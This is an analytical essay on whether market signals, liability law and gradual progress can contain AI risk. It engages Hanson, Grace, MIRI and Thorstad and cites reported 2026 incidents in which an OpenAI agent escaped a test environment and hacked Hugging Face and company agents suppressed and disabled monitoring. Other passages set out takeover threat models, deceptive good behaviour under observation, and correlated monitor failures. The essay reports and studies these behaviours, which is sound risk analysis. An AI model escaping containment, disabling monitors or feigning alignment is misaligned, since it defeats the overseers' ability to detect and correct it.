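The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI companies already get a signal much like a price. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he imagines a taxi firm whose AI schedules the cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He argues more generally in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that when an AI does something its makers and customers didn't want, most of the harm falls on them, so they have good reason to test it, especially in unusual situations. For failures that could hurt outsiders more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

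Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, expects customers to influence the design of AI too. The takeover argument is most worrying for a system that pursues its goal by every available means. Such a system would cause its users trouble well before it became dangerous, because small errors in its instructions would lead to large surprises. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to those who advance the company in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI may feel the same. But Grace expects the market to supply more of this goal-seeking than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers.

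Self-driving cars fit Hanson's account well because they had to become reliable before they could spread. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026, Waymo's self-driving taxis had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Crashes happen in public, and everyone knows whose car was involved. Skorburg contrasts these cars with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves and which companies released even though their reliability lagged far behind their abilities. He thinks this unreliability protects people from an AI takeover, but only for now. If he is right, customers who demand more reliable agents are also asking companies to remove a safeguard.

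In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). So liability can give AI companies a reason to be careful, though in this case the suit came four months after the break-in.

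The suit alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has worked constructively with the office. Whoever is right, the public depends largely on the company to find out what went wrong, whereas a copper shortage raises the price, so buyers learn of it even if mine owners disclose nothing.

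Liability is also limited by what a company is worth, so it works much better for ordinary accidents than for human extinction. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, or 80,000 times as much, and no insurer could cover the difference. The company's owners would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but only if they believe in the risk.

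### Whether an AI could hide the warning

A capable AI might also hide the evidence. Boone reports that the attorney general cited an OpenAI finding, published in October 2026, that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why this could get worse. It compares safety tests to checking whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Behaving well until there is a chance to seize control is an obvious strategy that even fairly unintelligent people can manage.

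The catch per hour of northern cod was misleading in a similar way, although no deception was involved. With AI, the number of known incidents depends both on how often systems misbehave and on how often someone catches them. If systems become twice as likely to misbehave and half as likely to be caught, the number of known incidents doesn't change.

But a system has to become good at deception before it can hide much, so its early attempts should be clumsy and give people some warning while AI is still weak. MIRI accepts that the first systems to plot against their evaluators have been relatively bad at it, but worries that people will conclude the behaviour is harmless. The Hugging Face lawsuit suggests that at least some officials take early failures seriously. The warning will be most useful if companies and governments respond before the failures become hard to detect, because a later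 fall in reported incidents could mean either that AI has become safer or that it hides more.

### Whether there is enough time

Hanson expects AI to improve gradually. Breakthroughs are common in narrow fields, but a broad ability depends on many small advances, so it improves fairly smoothly. He therefore doubts that one project will suddenly leap far ahead of the others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he says that people should usually wait until a problem appears in substantial form before trying to solve it, because by then they will know more about it and the money they saved in the meantime will have grown. He allows for exceptions.

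Even on Hanson's terms, the case for waiting has weakened. When he wrote *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he could say that no AI system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Agents have since escaped from test environments and interfered with monitoring. These incidents fall far short of a coup, but they give researchers the kind of concrete detail he advised them to wait for.

Gradual change can also be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years, as it does now. If it doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in the three years a legislature might spend on a law.

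The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself so quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He also warns against the "Malthusian mistake" of assuming that rapid growth will continue. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

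Whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each advance is than the one before. Suppose AI does the research, its first doubling in ability takes a year, and a system twice as able works twice as fast. Progress then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. If each takes 1.5 times as much work, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven, and if the pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into four years. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

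Thorstad's example of computer chips is on the fast side of that line. He reports that research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, while their capacity kept doubling about every two years. That is about 21 doublings, so each one took only about 14% more work than the last. This doesn't show that AI will improve explosively, because minds differ from chips and a cleverer AI may still have to wait for experiments or more computers. But diminishing returns alone don't rule it out.

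MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people and so do about two hundred years of work every week. It concedes that tests would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make shopping a hundred times faster. But it argues that they would plan more carefully and run smaller, quicker experiments. This might shorten many delays, but no one knows by how much, and Steven Pinker's objection that knowledge requires experiments applies here too.

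Laws change slowly compared with AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, 80 months after the proposal. If the length of the coding tasks that AI can handle doubles every seven months, it will grow about 2,750-fold in those 80 months. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, which was soon enough because the ozone layer changed slowly.

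However, governments do not always need a new law. California sued OpenAI under existing rules on public nuisance and unfair business practices. Technical defences can be faster still. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, but only once someone has found the flaw. Log4Shell, a flaw in software that much of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for about eight years.

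### Whether AI would resist

Ore becomes harder to mine as miners use up the best deposits, but it doesn't react to their plans. A better comparison for AI from the history of scarcity is stem rust, the fungus that Norman Borlaug bred wheat to resist. In 1998 scientists in Uganda found a new strain that could infect wheat carrying one of the most widely used resistance genes, and breeders had to develop new varieties. They have largely kept up, but the fungus changes by chance mutation and can't study the breeders' methods.

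A capable AI might study its overseers and work against them without any hostility. MIRI compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces only because that helps it win. MIRI expects a superhuman AI to hide its abilities, make itself indispensable and simultaneously prepare several ways to take over. If defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, their chance of stopping all ten would be only about 60%.

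Hanson answers that people already live among organisations far more intelligent than any one person, and that rival organisations keep them in check. Armies deter other armies, and an employee exploited by one firm can move to another. In the same way, a dangerous AI would face other AIs, and people would have AI advisers. Hanson also thinks that laws and the fear of punishment restrain people more than kindness does. A group that seized everyone else's property would set a precedent that might make it the next victim.

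MIRI doesn't think the benefits of trade would protect people. A far more capable partner can gain from trading with a weaker one, but it has no reason to trade if it would gain more by taking what the weaker one has. Once people had cars, they stopped giving horses food and shelter in exchange for work, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. Hanson's argument about deterrence is better than the argument from trade because it doesn't depend on people remaining useful. But it works only if no group of AIs can win so completely that it has nothing to fear afterwards.

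The protection that rival AIs offer also depends on how similar they are. If five AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous plans and their errors are independent, only one dangerous plan in 100,000 will get past all five. If they all miss the same plans, one in ten will. Companies train their systems in similar ways on much the same text, so the systems' errors are probably not independent. Kokotajlo has a larger worry, that every AI near the frontier might be disloyal, but shared errors also weaken the idea that AIs would police one another.

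Developers have some advantages over an AI that no general has over an enemy. They can copy it, test it in thousands of staged situations, inspect its internal workings and restore an earlier version. These advantages are large as long as the developers control the system and it can't tell a staged situation from a real one.

### Whether there is only one try

People can usually recover from a shortage. After the 1973 oil shock, drivers bought smaller cars, and even the northern cod fishery reopened after 32 years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the first failure with superhuman AI would be final. MIRI says the problem has to be solved "on the first critical try".

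The argument has three steps. First, developers make AI behave acceptably by letting it fail, correcting it and trying again. Second, while a system is too weak to take over, tests can't show what it would do if it were strong enough. Third, if a system that is strong enough has the wrong aims, no one will be able to correct it. Developers therefore have to give the right aims to the first system that is strong enough, without having tested how any system behaves when it could take over.

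Critics expect many smaller failures first. Hanson thinks people will deal with most problems as they appear, and that the worst will resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners, events that rarely threaten the rest of the world. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, says that roughly the first two thirds of the book tell a story that dates mostly from 2005 to 2008, in which an AI improves itself so fast that its aims change beyond recognition. If progress is slower, developers will have many systems of intermediate ability to learn from.

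The critics were right that there would be smaller failures, which have already begun, but this doesn't refute the argument, because hundreds of small failures could still be followed by a first system able to take over. Small failures help prevent a large one only to the extent that they have the same causes. Suppose the first such system would have a 30% chance of a fatal fault if developers learned nothing beforehand, and two thirds of that risk comes from faults that also show up in weaker systems. Even if developers removed all of those faults, a risk of about 10% would remain. The remaining risk would be small if nearly all the faults showed up early, but early failures would help much less if the worst fault is that an AI behaves well only while it is weak.

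Grace is also hopeful because the first try may not have to be perfect. People's values differ, and most people still live together. An AI that learned human values slightly wrong might be no worse than a stranger. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose also ruins a picture of a face, but AI programs that learn from photographs rarely leave it out. Her argument is persuasive for ordinary errors in learning. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real aims could be almost anything.

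People have succeeded on the first try before. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954, physicists expected an American hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had misjudged one of its ingredients. They survived this error and learned from it. Both groups had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but MIRI points out that no one has a comparable theory of how an AI's training determines what it will do once it has power.

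### Ingenuity and the forecast that data would run out

Nearly every useful idea about copper made the shortage less severe, but with AI, ingenuity also creates the hazard. Better ways to monitor AI make people safer, while better ways to train it bring potentially dangerous systems closer. A forecast about AI's own raw material shows how well ingenuity can advance AI.

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated when these collections would use up the available text. They estimated that books, scientific papers, computer code, news and the better parts of the web contained about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, and that this stock was growing by 4% to 5% a year. The largest training collection held about 2 trillion words,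 and such collections were doubling about every 16 months. At those rates, the collections would catch up with the stock in about three years.

As a check, they estimated how much computing power developers would have. The best amount of text for training grows with the square root of computing power, so a hundred times as much computing power calls for ten times as much text. Both methods gave a median date in 2024, and Villalobos and colleagues concluded that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. There was about 80 times as much lower-quality text, but it would last only until between 2030 and 2050, again because use was growing exponentially.

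They revised the forecast in 2024. If training datasets kept growing quickly, models would use up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or a year or two earlier if companies trained small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Private messages and posts on closed platforms might triple the supply, but would delay the date by only about a year and a half.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told a large AI conference, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (Low, 2024). Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that pre-training as people knew it would end.

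The text did not run out when predicted, partly because the first estimate of the stock was too low. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. That was already more than the central estimate for all high-quality text. The Chinese company Alibaba trained a 2025 model on about 36 trillion tokens, including text written by earlier models. The stock of "high-quality text" grew as methods improved, as copper reserves had, because developers used better filters to find more of it on the ordinary web.

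Developers also found a substitute for new human text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This requires problems and a way of checking answers, but no new human text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Models can also write their own practice material, keeping only solutions that pass the check. Better algorithms helped too. In their revision, Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling about 2.5-fold a year, partly because models were learning more from the same data. By 2026 AI was solving famous mathematics problems whose answers were not in any existing text.

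The forecasters had anticipated much of this. In 2022 they listed synthetic data and more efficient learning among the reasons they might be wrong, and in 2024 they thought developers would probably overcome the shortage. Sutskever expected synthetic data and agents to come next, much as M. King Hubbert expected nuclear power to follow oil. Some readers took the forecast to mean that AI would stall, and it was mainly in that sense that it failed. Human text is still finite, and reinforcement learning works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

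This outcome removes one reason to expect AI to stop short of human ability. Anyone who trusts people to find ways around a shortage of copper should expect them to find ways around a shortage of text too. Other limits might still keep AI below human ability, including the supply of chips and electricity and the diminishing returns that Thorstad describes.

The failed forecast suggests that AI's abilities may improve faster than its safety, because a program can check a proof, but no one can yet write one that checks whether a model would stay honest if it could take over. Safety researchers can check something narrower, such as whether a monitor catches misbehaviour they planted themselves. The failed forecast does not show that AI is dangerous, since a more capable system is a threat only if it has harmful aims and people can't control it.
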